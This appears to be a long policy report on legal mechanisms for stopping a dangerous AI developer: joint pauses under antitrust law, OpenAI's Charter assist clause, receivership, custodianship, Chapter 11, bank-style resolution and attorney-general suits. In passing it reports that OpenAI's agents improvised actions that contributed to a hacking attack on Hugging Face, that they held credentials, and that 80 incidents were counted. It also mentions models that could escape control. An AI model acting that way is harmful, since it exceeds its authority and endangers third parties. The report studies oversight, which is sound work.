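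Mark Zuckerberg did not join them. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, he argued that developers already have a strong incentive to correct their models because consumers won't buy a dangerous product. This incentive works for faults that customers notice and suffer from, but it is much weaker for a disaster that would mostly harm people who never bought the product.

The leaders' claim needs a qualification. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some work alone in 2026, but they say they can't stay paused while others catch up.

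Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by continuing even if the others stop. But Anthropic said in June that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so in a way it could verify. If Anthropic means this and its rivals feel the same, they mainly lack assurance about one another, and inspectors could provide much of it. Felstead is more doubtful, because a developer that cheated could win the market.

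Coordination would change the model's result because the most capable replacements would stop too. Suppose the members of an agreement account for 80 of the 100 points and outsiders replace half of what the members give up. Total risk falls by 40 points, and every member can keep its safety researchers. The size of the reduction then depends mostly on the outsiders. If developers in a country that refused to join replaced nearly everything, the agreement would achieve little, which is why Anthropic wants a pause to include companies in several countries. Its other conditions are advance rules for what starts the pause, what ends it and who judges disputes.

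### Whether competition law allows a joint pause

A board that stops development alone needs no agreement with rivals, so it has little to fear from competition law. A joint pause is legally riskier because Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Judges weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they ordinarily condemn agreements to limit output without hearing the justification. Felstead warns that a promise among rivals to stop developing products could count as such an agreement.

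Courts might not accept safety as a defence either. An association of engineers once banned competitive bidding among its members, arguing that competing on price would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient toward a pause that averts a catastrophe, but a company that joined one would risk years of litigation and triple damages. The features that make a pause credible, such as inspections and penalties for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

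He considers it easier to defend a design in which each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tests the models and triggers pauses. Even then, one company's failed test would stop another company's work, so a court might still see an agreement between the companies.

Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks existing law leaves room for cooperation on safety and has offered to meet any developer with a concern. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large companies would use the combination to keep out newcomers. Sharing information about security flaws is probably safe under antitrust law, by analogy with a 2014 cybersecurity policy. But that policy does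 not settle whether rivals may agree on the pace of development or the timing of releases, which a pause requires.

By early October, AI companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking its contributors whether an exemption was necessary. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* advises that existing statutes sheltering joint research give only partial protection. Directors can therefore lawfully stop alone, though this may achieve little, or agree to a joint stop that could achieve far more but may be illegal.

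### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

A promise in OpenAI's Charter would avoid some of the waste of simply closing. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI commits to stop competing with it and start assisting it. The Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggests that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In the model's terms, a careful developer would take over the work, and OpenAI's safety researchers could continue theirs.

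The promise survived the 2025 restructuring. Not For Private Gain reports that the agreements with the attorneys general require OpenAI's operating company to adopt the Charter as the principles for carrying out its mission, and that the Charter is still on the company's website. But OpenAI has said little about how it now regards the promise. New principles it published in April 2026 do not mention stepping aside for a rival, according to a press report carried by index.vn. They do not cancel the Charter, but they suggest that management does not plan to use the clause.

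The clause's trigger is hard to apply. Altman said in 2026 that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. A company that expects to finish first will not conclude that a rival is about to beat it. If several developers are equally close, the clause has no rule for which should give way. It also doesn't specify who decides whether a rival is safety-conscious enough, and OpenAI's directors would have to judge a competitor largely from the outside.

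Lending researchers to another developer would be fairly simple, but handing over computers or model weights could involve suppliers' contracts and Microsoft's licence. The Foundation must approve any sale or merger of material assets in writing, and must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control. Competition authorities could also spend months examining a merger. OpenAI could probably stop competing on its own initiative without breaking the law, but a written agreement for one leading developer to leave the market and help another is the kind the Sherman Act targets.

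The promise could still be useful. OpenAI could name an outside panel to judge whether a rival meets the trigger, and draft an agreement covering staff, computers and weights. It could then use the Justice Department's business-review process to ask, before any crisis, whether the department would challenge the arrangement. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to explain how it has prepared in its first annual report on its mission. OpenAI has not publicly described any preparations.

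## Receivership: handing the company to an outside administrator

Directors may want the dangerous work to stop while the company keeps paying its safety researchers and serving its customers. If they do not trust the chief executive to manage this and doubt they can do it themselves, they could try to hand the company to an outside administrator. American law provides for several kinds of administrator, but most exist to protect someone's financial interests, and a financially healthy company with a dangerous product rarely meets the conditions for appointing one.

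### What an administrator takes over

A receiver for an insolvent Delaware company takes charge of its assets and business, collects what others owe it, conducts its lawsuits and hires agents. Under section 292 of the Delaware Code, title to the company's property passes to the receiver automatically, except for land outside the state. The directors and officers lose control of it. The receiver answers to the Court of Chancery, which sets the receiver's powers and decides how long they last. The receiver's fees come out of the assets before creditors or stockholders get anything. If the reason for liquidating disappears, the court can order the receiver to return what remains.

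A receiver with legal title to the model weights could do little with them without the passwords, and would have to learn from the staff where each copy is and who can open it. The receiver must also file a complete inventory of the company's assets with the court, and should ask the judge to seal the part about the weights, because a public list of copies would help thieves.

The administrators differ in who can ask for them and what they have to achieve:

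| Administrator | Who may ask | Ground | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver of an insolvent company (Delaware, section 291) | A creditor or stockholder | Insolvency | Protecting the assets for creditors and stockholders |
| Receiver of a dissolved company (Delaware, section 279) | A creditor, stockholder or director, or anyone else who shows good cause | Dissolution | Settling the company's unfinished business |
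| Custodian (Delaware, section 226) | A stockholder | A failed election of directors, a harmful deadlock on the board, or an abandoned business | Continuing the business, unless the company has abandoned it or the court orders otherwise |
| Chapter 11 trustee (federal bankruptcy law) | A creditor or other interested party, or the Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog | Fraud, dishonesty, incompetence or gross mismanagement, or the interests of creditors and owners | Preserving the value of the company's property, mainly for creditors |
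| Bank receiver (federal banking law) | Nobody has to ask, because a regulator makes the appointment | Insolvency, an unsafe condition, serious breaches of law, the bank's own consent, and others | Protecting insured depositors at the least cost to the insurance fund |

### The Delaware grounds and a healthy company

The four directors from the first section govern a growing company that pays its bills, and its only problem is that its model might kill people.

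A board in a safety crisis cannot rely on insolvency to get a receiver appointed. Even when a company is insolvent, a judge appoints a receiver only if special circumstances suggest that it would do some good, according to Morris James' *Chancery Denies Motion Seeking Appointment of a Receiver*. A developer that withdrew all its products would eventually become insolvent, but by then its creditors could also apply for a receiver, and they would want the weights sold.

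To have a custodian appointed to end a board deadlock, a stockholder must prove that the directors are too divided to act, that the division threatens the business with irreparable injury, and that the stockholders cannot end it. Morris James describes a six-member board that met the first condition because it had split three to three over a deal and the chief executive's future. A seven-member board split four to three is not deadlocked, because four directors are a majority.

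Anthropic's board could have split evenly while it had six members. The danger might then have counted as a threat to the business, because judges include harm to a company's reputation, customer relationships and staff morale. But a stockholder that can fix the board itself cannot ask a judge to do it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have ended the deadlock at Anthropic by filling its empty seat on the board, and at OpenAI the Foundation can replace any director.

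A failed election of directors is an easier ground, because the stockholder does not have to prove injury. It suits companies with two equal owners. It could hardly arise at OpenAI, where the Foundation alone elects the board. At Anthropic, an election would probably fail only if the trustees could not agree.

Abandonment of the business is another ground for appointing a custodian. Suppose OpenAI's board stops training and withdraws every product, and the investors then vote down a dissolution. After a "reasonable time", which section 226 of the Delaware Code does not define, the Foundation could apply as a stockholder and argue that the company has abandoned its business. A custodian appointed on this ground has no duty to continue the business and could liquidate the company even though its investors had voted against dissolution. The investors would argue that a company which pays researchers,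 guards its models and may reopen has not abandoned its business. They would probably win, at least for the first year. If they lost, the custodian could sell the model weights unless the judge forbade it.

After a dissolution, section 279 gives directors their clearest route to a receiver, but they would still have to show good cause, which Richards, Layton & Finger's *Delaware Custodians* (2022) describes as a potentially heavy burden. A credible danger from the weights ought to count as good cause. The court can issue whatever orders and injunctions "justice and equity shall require", so the directors could ask it to appoint someone who understands computer security and to forbid any sale of the weights without a hearing. But the receiver's job is to finish the company's business, and guarding a model could take far longer.

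Delaware judges also have an older power, outside these sections, to appoint a receiver for a solvent company when fraud or gross mismanagement threatens it with great loss. They use it very rarely and are just as reluctant to close a solvent business. In a 2008 case that Morris James summarises, the court said it would do so only for "extraordinary reasons". A threat of mass death would be an extraordinary reason, but nobody appears to have made that argument to the Court of Chancery.

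### Whether the board can ask for a custodian

A board cannot apply for a custodian itself, but a director who owns shares can apply as a stockholder, and so can the OpenAI Foundation or Anthropic's Trust. The board can then decline to oppose the application and agree on some of the facts, which saves time. But other stockholders may object, and the judge still has to find one of the statutory grounds even if the board consents.

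If the court did appoint a custodian, the default duty to continue the business would make a safety stop harder, since a frontier developer's business is to train and sell models. The duty would still allow some halts, because a custodian can manage prudently, and a prudent manager might stop one dangerous model and go on selling safer ones. But withdrawing every model for a year would need an express order from the court.

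Judges can give such an order because the duty applies "except when the Court shall otherwise order". Writing for a majority of the Delaware Supreme Court in *Shawe v. Elting*, Seitz (2017) read those words broadly, but repeated an earlier warning that custodians' powers should normally be kept to a minimum. The case, which concerned the translation company TransPerfect, is the best guide to what happens when a court takes a profitable business away from people who are still fighting over it.

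### TransPerfect

Elizabeth Elting and Philip Shawe founded TransPerfect in 1992, while they were a couple. By 2017 it had more than 3,500 full-time employees. Elting owned half the shares, Shawe 49% and his mother 1%. The founders were the only two directors and shared the post of chief executive. After they separated, they blocked each other's decisions about hiring, pay, leases and acquisitions, though the company made money throughout. Shawe also secretly read Elting's e-mails, including thousands to and from her lawyers.

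| Date | Event | Days since the petition |
|---|---|---|
| 23 May 2014 | Elting asks the Court of Chancery for a custodian to sell the company | 0 |
| 3 December 2014 | The court refuses to appoint an interim custodian before the trial | 194 |
| March 2015 | After a six-day trial, the court appoints a lawyer, Robert Pincus, but only as a mediator | About 300 |
| 13 August 2015 | The court orders Pincus to sell the company and makes him a third director until then | 447 |
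| 18 July 2016 | The court approves the plan for an auction | 787 |
| 13 February 2017 | The Delaware Supreme Court upholds both orders | 997 |
| 19 November 2017 | Pincus signs an agreement to sell Elting's shares to Shawe | 1,276 |
| 15 February 2018 | The Court of Chancery approves the agreement | 1,364 |
| 3 May 2018 | The Supreme Court upholds the approval | 1,441 |

Pincus had a vote on the board almost 15 months after Elting applied. By comparison, 69 days passed between the first improvised message from OpenAI's agents and the discovery of the Hugging Face attack. A judge might move faster in an emergency, but Delaware Corporate & Commercial Litigation Blog's *Chancery Refuses to Appoint Temporary Custodian for Deadlocked Company* (2014) treats the court's early refusal as a sign that even an obvious deadlock does not guarantee an appointment. The final appeal came nearly four years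 after the petition, according to Fox Rothschild's *Chancery Approves Sale of TransPerfect Global, Inc* (2018).

The court considered leaving Pincus on the board as a permanent tie-breaker, which is closer to what a safety-minded board would want. It refused because the founders were fairly young and a judge might have had to supervise the company for decades. A dangerous model raises the same problem, because nobody can tell the court when the model will stop being dangerous.

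One justice dissented from the order to sell, arguing that section 226 does not let a court force stockholders to give up their shares. She noted that nobody had found an earlier case in which a custodian sold a company over a stockholder's objection. Cole Schotz's *Delaware Court Orders Sale of Solvent Company's Stock Despite Shareholder Objections* reports that the ruling prompted a bill to restrict the court's power. The section's published history lists no amendment since then, so the court's broad reading still applies.

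*In re TransPerfect Global, Inc* (Bouchard, 2018) describes the auction in detail. Bouchard, the judge who ran the case, had told Pincus to keep the business going and get the best value for the stockholders. Pincus's bankers approached about 97 firms, and 16 made initial offers of between $480 million and $1.04 billion. The last serious bidders were Shawe and H.I.G., the owner of TransPerfect's main competitor. H.I.G. offered $925 million, but after deductions and tax the stockholders would have received $554 million. Shawe's $770 million offer left them with $574.5 million, had fewer conditions and kept nearly all the staff. Elting was to receive about $287 million after tax.

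The founder whose conduct the court had criticised most severely ended up owning the whole company. Elting had asked the judge to bar him from bidding, but the judge refused because that would be "unduly punitive". A frontier developer's custodian could face the same situation if investors financed a bid by the chief executive the directors had wanted to stop. Unless the judge's instructions made safety a condition of the sale, the custodian might have to sell to that chief executive.

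The auction also shows that a technology company can lose staff during a long transition. More than 11 people left near the end of the bidding, starting with the chief technology officer and the chief information officer, and one bidder cited departures as a reason for withdrawing. Shawe claimed that more than 70% of TransPerfect's translation jobs used software belonging to a separate company that he and Elting owned equally, which left buyers unsure of their right to it. About 65 bidders signed confidentiality agreements before they saw private information. Anyone auctioning a frontier developer would have to keep the weights and training methods out of the documents they showed to bidders.

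Pincus could withstand Shawe's pressure partly because the court gave him immunity from lawsuits and made TransPerfect pay his legal costs. Shawe sued him twice in federal court anyway. Anyone who took charge of a $1 trillion developer against its founders' wishes would need at least the same protection.

### Chapter 11 and the duty to creditors

A bankruptcy filing is much faster than an application for a custodian. A majority of the board can ordinarily file without a stockholder vote, using Chapter 11, the part of American bankruptcy law for businesses that hope to reorganise. The filing takes effect the same day and automatically stops most creditors from suing the company or collecting what it owes them.

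A company that files for Chapter 11 bankruptcy normally keeps its existing managers in charge, under a judge's supervision. The judge replaces them with a trustee if somebody proves fraud, dishonesty, incompetence or gross mismanagement, or if a trustee would better serve creditors and owners. Continuing to train a model after credible safety warnings might count as gross mismanagement, but judges usually apply that term to how managers handle money and property.

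A financially healthy developer would struggle to stay in Chapter 11. The law does not require insolvency, but judges dismiss cases filed in bad faith. In January 2023 the federal appeals court that covers Delaware ordered the dismissal of a case filed by a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary that faced lawsuits over talcum powder. The subsidiary was not in financial distress because it could draw on about $61.5 billion from its parent companies. A developer with $131.8 billion in cash would be in a similar position on the day of a halt. After several months with no revenue and continuing bills for computing power, it would have a much stronger argument for staying in Chapter 11.

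Chapter 11 would then offer the board two advantages. First, the company could reject contracts it no longer wanted, such as its take-or-pay deals for computers. The supplier could claim its losses, but would have to wait with the other creditors and might not be paid in full. Second, under section 303 of the Delaware Code, a company in bankruptcy can carry out the judge's orders, including an order to dissolve, without a further vote by its directors or stockholders. Investors who could block an ordinary dissolution would lose that veto, though they could still object to the plan in court.

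Rejecting a licence the company has granted to somebody else would achieve less, because section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code generally lets the holder of an intellectual property licence keep using what it already has. Spencer Fane notes that companies often litigate over this section. Microsoft would surely invoke it if OpenAI tried to use bankruptcy to take back its models.

The greatest drawback is that whoever runs the company, whether a trustee or the old managers, has a duty to preserve value for creditors. If a rival offered $50 billion for a model, an administrator who preferred to seal it would need a reason that the judge accepted. The simplest reason would be that the sale was illegal. A trustee has to obey state law, and in 1986 the Supreme Court held that a trustee could not abandon property contaminated with toxic waste in breach of laws that protected public health. The same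 reasoning could stop a trustee from handing over a dangerous model in breach of a safety statute, but hardly any statute yet forbids such a transfer.

A company in bankruptcy usually sells its assets under section 363. It proposes a buyer, notifies creditors and asks the judge to approve. The buyer then takes the assets free of most claims against the old owner. If the sale includes personal data that the company had promised to protect, the judge may appoint a privacy ombudsman, an independent official who reports on the consequences but cannot veto the sale. No official has to report on whether the buyer of an AI model can be trusted with it. Congress could fairly easily extend the ombudsman's role to include this.

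### How FTX sold its share of Anthropic

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, made the best-known sale of AI assets by a bankrupt company, selling shares in an AI company rather than model weights. It filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Early that morning its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, signed control over to John Ray, a specialist in failed companies, who became chief executive. Ray was not a trustee, and no judge had to appoint him. A board can bring in an outsider in the same way at any time, even without a bankruptcy, though a later board can dismiss that person.

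FTX's businesses had paid about $500 million for Anthropic shares, which amounted to roughly 8% of the company by early 2024. In February 2024, the judge approved a procedure for selling them. FTX sold about two-thirds in March for $884 million, with an Abu Dhabi state investor as the largest buyer, and the rest by June for about $450 million. The shares carried no votes, so the sale gave no one power over Anthropic.

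FTX's administrators got creditors far more for its Anthropic shares than FTX had spent on them, but they sold early. If later share issues had reduced the stake to 3%, it would have been worth about $33 billion at the price of Anthropic's November 2026 listing. A bankruptcy estate has to pay waiting creditors, so it sells what it can at the price it can get. An administrator with that task would find it hard to justify storing a model's weights for years because a safer owner might appear.

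### How regulators take over a failing bank

A resolution regime is a statute that lets a public authority take over a failing firm quickly. Banks have the most developed one, because a year-long court case would be useless once depositors had started rushing to withdraw their money. In the United States, the usual receiver is the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which also insures deposits.

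The largest US banks have to plan for their own failure years in advance. Each writes a "living will" that shows how it could be closed without bringing down the rest of the financial system. The plan identifies the operations that must not stop and the staff, contracts and computer systems they need. Regulators can reject a bad plan and limit the bank's growth until the plan improves. In April 2016 they rejected the plans of five of the country's eight most important banks.

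Regulators can appoint a receiver for a bank before it runs out of money if it is in an unsafe condition, conceals its records or seriously breaks the law, or if its board consents. Federal law protects directors who consent in good faith from lawsuits by the bank's stockholders and creditors. Delaware law offers the four directors no such simple option.

The FDIC then takes over the powers of the bank's directors, officers and stockholders all at once. For 90 days, most parties to contracts with the bank cannot cancel them without the FDIC's permission. Stockholders can challenge the takeover only afterwards. If no buyer is ready, the FDIC moves the good parts of the business into a bridge bank, a temporary bank that it controls and can normally run for up to two years.

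Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, went through all this in March 2023:

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| Wednesday 8 March | The bank announces a $1.8 billion loss on securities and a plan to raise money |
| Thursday 9 March | Depositors withdraw $42 billion |
| Friday 10 March, morning | California's regulator closes the bank and appoints the FDIC as receiver |
| Sunday 12 March, evening | The government promises that all depositors will have their money the next day |
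| Monday 13 March | A bridge bank opens under a new chief executive |
| Sunday 26 March | First Citizens, another bank, agrees to buy most of the business |

The regulators took control less than two days after the bank's announcement. Customers could use their accounts again after one weekend, and the FDIC found a buyer in 16 days. It offered staff one and a half times their pay to stay for 45 days. The FDIC first estimated its loss at $20 billion. Although supervisors had the power to act quickly, they had known about some of the bank's weaknesses for more than a year without forcing it to correct them.

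### What a version for AI developers would need

The most important change would be to the trigger, because a developer can be extremely profitable on the day its model becomes dangerous. The statute would have to let an agency step in for reasons of safety. It might require outside evaluators to find that a model could cause mass deaths or escape control and that management cannot or will not contain it. The consent of the developer's board should be a separate ground for receivership, and its directors should have the same protection from lawsuits that bank directors have. The four directors could then vote on Monday morning and hand over the company the same day.

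The agency would need engineers who could shut down a training run, find copies of a model and judge whether a restart was safe. It would also need secure storage for the weights. A living will would make this much easier if it included the register of copies described in the section on closing the company.

Something like a bridge bank could limit the damage to customers. The agency would move older, safer models and the staff who run them into a temporary company, which would keep serving hospitals and businesses. The halted model and the training computers would stay behind under guard. Revenue from the older models would pay many of the bills while the agency looked for a buyer or returned the company to its owners.

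Without that revenue, the cost would be large but not absurd. The hypothetical developer in the section on contracts and debts loses $1.3 billion a week after it stops its products. Over a year, it would lose $67.6 billion, and its own cash would cover $46 billion of that. The remaining $21.6 billion is close to the FDIC's first estimate of the cost of Silicon Valley Bank's failure. A 5% levy on the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at the rates they reported in autumn 2026, would raise about $5.9 billion a year and cover the shortfall in less than four years.

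Stockholders would probably sue for compensation, since the government would be taking control of a valuable business. Shawe's mother raised a related constitutional argument when the court ordered the sale of TransPerfect, but the Delaware Supreme Court would not consider it because she had not raised it at trial. A statute that left the stockholders as owners and returned the company once it was safe would be easier to defend than one that eliminated their ownership.

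Nobody appears to have published a full design for such a regime. The closest proposals adapt other parts of financial supervision. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) draws on the idea that supervisors should watch for risks building up across a whole industry as well as in single firms. It proposes a governance unit with its own technical capacity, and tiers to avoid placing a disproportionate burden on small and open-source developers. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose an outside supervisor with the authority to stop a developer's work. That would help a board whose chief executive refused to halt a model, but somebody would still have to run the company afterwards.

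Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest how a regime could start without a new law. They point out that banking supervision began as an agreement among banks and became compulsory only later. They propose that developers first publish who can stop their work, then give an outsider that power by contract, with legislation coming last. A developer could apply this to receivership by naming an outside administrator in its charter and defining the events that would put the administrator in charge. Delaware law lets a charter give the board's powers to somebody else. Stockholders would have to approve the amendment, so the best time to adopt it is before a company sells shares to the public.

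### Objections

An administrator does not need experience running a frontier AI laboratory, because the job does not include building the next model. Keeping a training run stopped, paying staff and serving customers with older models takes ordinary management and a few dozen good engineers. Deciding when to restart is much harder, and the administrator should leave that to a separate panel of evaluators. Expertise would still be harder to find than it was for Pincus, an experienced corporate lawyer who could hire bankers and accountants who had sold many companies before. Few people have run a frontier AI laboratory, and most of them work for a rival or for the company in question.

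Losing the staff is a more serious problem. A bank clerk whose employer has just failed may be glad of 45 days at higher pay, but a senior AI researcher has better offers elsewhere. An agency could pay large bonuses and honour employees' shares, but it could not stop people from resigning. The agency would at least keep the computers and the weights, which OpenAI's directors could not have counted on in 2023.

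Governments might also abuse the power. An administration that disliked a developer's politics, or wanted its model for the military, could declare it unsafe. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* addresses a milder risk, that officials will misuse information developers report to the state. It recommends oversight boards, limits on what officials may use the information for, and an expiry date for the power. A takeover needs stricter limits. Congress could require a judge to review the evidence within a few days, and forbid the agency from using the model or giving it to another part of government.

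The handover could be the most dangerous moment. For a few hours, both the old managers and the new administrator would have access to the weights, and some of the people about to lose control would have a motive to copy them. The company's AI agents could also hold credentials, as they did at OpenAI in July. The administrator's engineers should therefore block large data transfers and cancel the agents' credentials before anyone tells the staff that the administrator is taking control.

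## What attorneys general and national governments can order

Directors can give orders only inside their own company. They cannot make Microsoft give up a model it has licensed, make investors vote for a dissolution or keep a rival's computers switched off. A government might be able to bind some of these parties, and its order would give the company a better excuse for breaking contracts than a board vote does. A board may therefore have to ask for a government order if it wants its decision to hold.

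Officials also act without being asked. In June 2026, a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models the same day. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over how it tests models.

### Charity law in Delaware and California

An attorney general is a state's chief legal officer and, in charity cases, acts for the people the charity exists to benefit. At OpenAI those people are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

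Two states supervise the OpenAI Foundation: Delaware, where its founders incorporated it in 2015, and California, where it has its headquarters. Their corporation statutes offer an attorney general different remedies:

| Remedy | Delaware | California, for charities formed there |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting a departure from the charity's purpose | No specific section; the Court of Chancery's general powers over charities | Section 5250 |
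| Removing directors | Section 225 covers disloyal directors, but only the corporation or someone suing on its behalf can use it | Section 5223, for dishonesty, gross abuse of authority or breach of duty |
| Appointing a receiver | Section 284, once the court has revoked the charter | Section 6513, while a dissolution case is pending |
| Ending the corporation | Section 284, for abuse, misuse or non-use of its powers | Sections 6510 and 6511, on grounds that include failure to carry out its purpose |

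Revoking the Foundation's charter would leave the operating company running. Section 284 also covers business corporations, so Delaware's attorney general could in principle seek to revoke the operating company's charter. But judges have generally reserved this penalty for sustained fraud or lawbreaking, and one reckless training run would probably not qualify. Removing the Foundation's directors would be more useful in a safety crisis, because the Foundation would keep its voting rights and new directors would exercise them.

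California's corporation statute gives its attorney general the clearer power to remove directors, but OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and only a corporation's home state can end its existence. California's authority over the nonprofit comes from the Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act, which covers out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets in California. The attorney general can investigate these charities and ask a judge to make them keep to their purposes. The judge could forbid a transaction or order a charity to use its assets properly. It is less certain that a California judge could remove a Delaware charity's directors, since the home state's law normally governs who sits on a board.

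### The requests to act against OpenAI

Soon after Sam Altman's return to OpenAI in 2023, the consumer campaign group Public Citizen urged California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to investigate whether to dissolve OpenAI's nonprofit, the most drastic remedy. In *Letter to California Attorney General on OpenAI’s Nonprofit Status*, the group's president, Weissman, argued that investors and staff had overruled the charity's directors, so the charity no longer controlled the business and could not be serving its purpose. He said its assets should go to another charity and cited as a model Blue Cross of California, a health insurer whose conversion to a for-profit business ended with more than $3.2 billion going to health foundations.

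Weissman relied on sections 6510 and 6511, an approach that would probably have failed against a Delaware corporation. His idea of moving the assets was stronger. If a new charity received the Foundation's special voting rights, it could replace the operating company's whole board, and the company would keep paying its safety staff.

A coalition of nonprofits, foundations and labour leaders took up that idea in April 2025. San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) asked Bonta to sue in order to halt OpenAI's planned restructuring, establish the full value of the charity's assets and transfer them to an independent nonprofit. The coalition argued that California had jurisdiction because OpenAI had built up its assets there and had little contact with Delaware. One case it cited, *Lidow v. Superior Court*, is a loose fit because it concerned the dismissed chief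 executive of a for-profit company.

OpenAI (2025) replied in May that it was "fully compliant with its legal obligations", but did not address how far Bonta's authority reached or which state's law applied. That spring, Not For Private Gain also asked both attorneys general to keep the nonprofit in control and to remove its directors if necessary.

Both attorneys general negotiated with OpenAI rather than removing a director or seeking a dissolution. In 2025 OpenAI dropped its original plan to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, after what the Delaware Department of Justice calls "engagement and prompting" by Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings. Jennings hired her own lawyers and the investment bank Moelis for a review that took more than a year, which is longer than a board could wait in an emergency.

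### How a state would enforce the 2025 agreements

Both attorneys general agreed in October 2025 not to oppose the revised restructuring, in return for 20 concessions. Bonta wrote his terms into the MOU, and Jennings set out hers in a statement of no objection. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the result "inherently contrary" to the charitable mission but much better than the first proposal.

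The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) largely settles the question that OpenAI had left open in May. Its opening clauses, which OpenAI signed, give OpenAI's nonprofit as an example of an out-of-state charity that California supervises. The agreement sets no penalty for a breach, sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and ends only if both sides consent in writing.

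If the SSC orders a halt and the company's managers refuse, the Foundation could replace the company's directors without going to court. If the Foundation's board would not do that, Bonta could sue the Foundation for an order making it uphold the committee's authority. A judge can issue a temporary order within days if delay would cause serious harm. If Bonta found that OpenAI had given him false information in 2025, he could also challenge the restructuring, because he agreed to it on condition that the information was accurate. But a judge would hesitate to undo a transaction that thousands of investors and employees have relied on for more than a year.

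The MOU protects cautious directors from the company, but it gives the public much less protection if the SSC does not want to halt a release. It authorizes the committee to stop a release without specifying when the committee must do so. Bonta would have to prove that the directors had breached their duty to the mission, and they could answer that they had studied the danger and judged it acceptable.

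Outsiders also struggle to tell whether OpenAI is complying. In a check published in September 2026, Not For Private Gain marked three commitments "potentially noncompliant": the rule that directors consider only the mission on safety matters, the promise of staff and resources for the nonprofit, and the requirement that most of the company's directors be independent. It noted that the two directors who joined in July run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Its authors are advocates, and they acknowledge that much of the relevant information is private. Bonta has better access, because the MOU entitles his office to meet senior company staff every quarter and members of a Foundation committee twice a year.

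### California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

Bonta opened a formal investigation in September 2026 and served a subpoena at the start of October, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November, 118 days after the company disclosed its agents' part in the attack.

Bonta alleges in the suit that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community at large, and that the company broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The press accounts of the suit mention neither charity law nor the MOU. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports his claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a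 flawed environment. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he counts 80 known incidents. OpenAI answered that it had been open about the problem and had strengthened its safeguards, and that the suit concerns a challenge every major laboratory has identified.

Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) puts the fines at $2,500 per violation, so OpenAI would owe $200,000 if a judge counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation. The total could be far larger if the judge counted every customer misled by a false safety promise. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices he calls dangerous, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

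The court order Bonta seeks matters more than the money. It would make OpenAI monitor its models and secure its testing environments. This is work inside the company, which the SSC may or may not have the power to halt. Section 17203 of California's Business and Professions Code also lets a judge appoint a receiver if necessary to prevent unfair competition. Unlike the main Delaware grounds for a receiver, it does not require insolvency, deadlock or a dissolution. Bonta is not known to have asked for a receiver, and a judge would surely try a narrower order first. But if OpenAI disobeyed that order, Section 17203 might be the shortest legal route to an outside administrator for a solvent developer.

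A trial could take years, and the claims are new. OpenAI can argue that a risk which has not yet hurt the public is not a nuisance, and that its published warnings show candour. The suit could also make directors and staff less willing to write down their worries, since Bonta's lawyers will look for documents showing that OpenAI knew of the danger. Directors should still write them down, because a clear record protects a board that acts on what it learns.

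### What Musk's defeat means for private plaintiffs

Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's mission as a private citizen. He claimed that Altman and Greg Brockman had broken their promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, two of his 26 original claims reached the jury: breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. He valued the suit at $134 billion, roughly 3,000 times the $44 million or $45 million he had given. He lost in May 2026, about 21 months after filing in federal court.

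Musk sued as a donor, which few other people could have done, because most of the people a dangerous model might kill never gave OpenAI anything. He also named California's attorney general, Bonta, in the suit. Bonta asked the judge to dismiss him, citing the constitutional rule that shields states from most suits in federal court (MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025)), so a donor cannot count on an attorney general as an ally. Donors also have less time to sue than California's attorney general, who has ten years to bring a charitable trust case.

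A private plaintiff's defeat does not generally bind a state that was not a party at trial, so both attorneys general can still argue that OpenAI has neglected its mission. MLex reports that in a joint letter to OpenAI's board about the deaths of young chatbot users, they wrote that the charitable mission requires safe deployment and that their offices would enforce this.

The case had one public benefit, the sworn testimony about the 2023 dismissal. But a private suit is too slow to help directors in a crisis and, judging by this case, not much of a threat.

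### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

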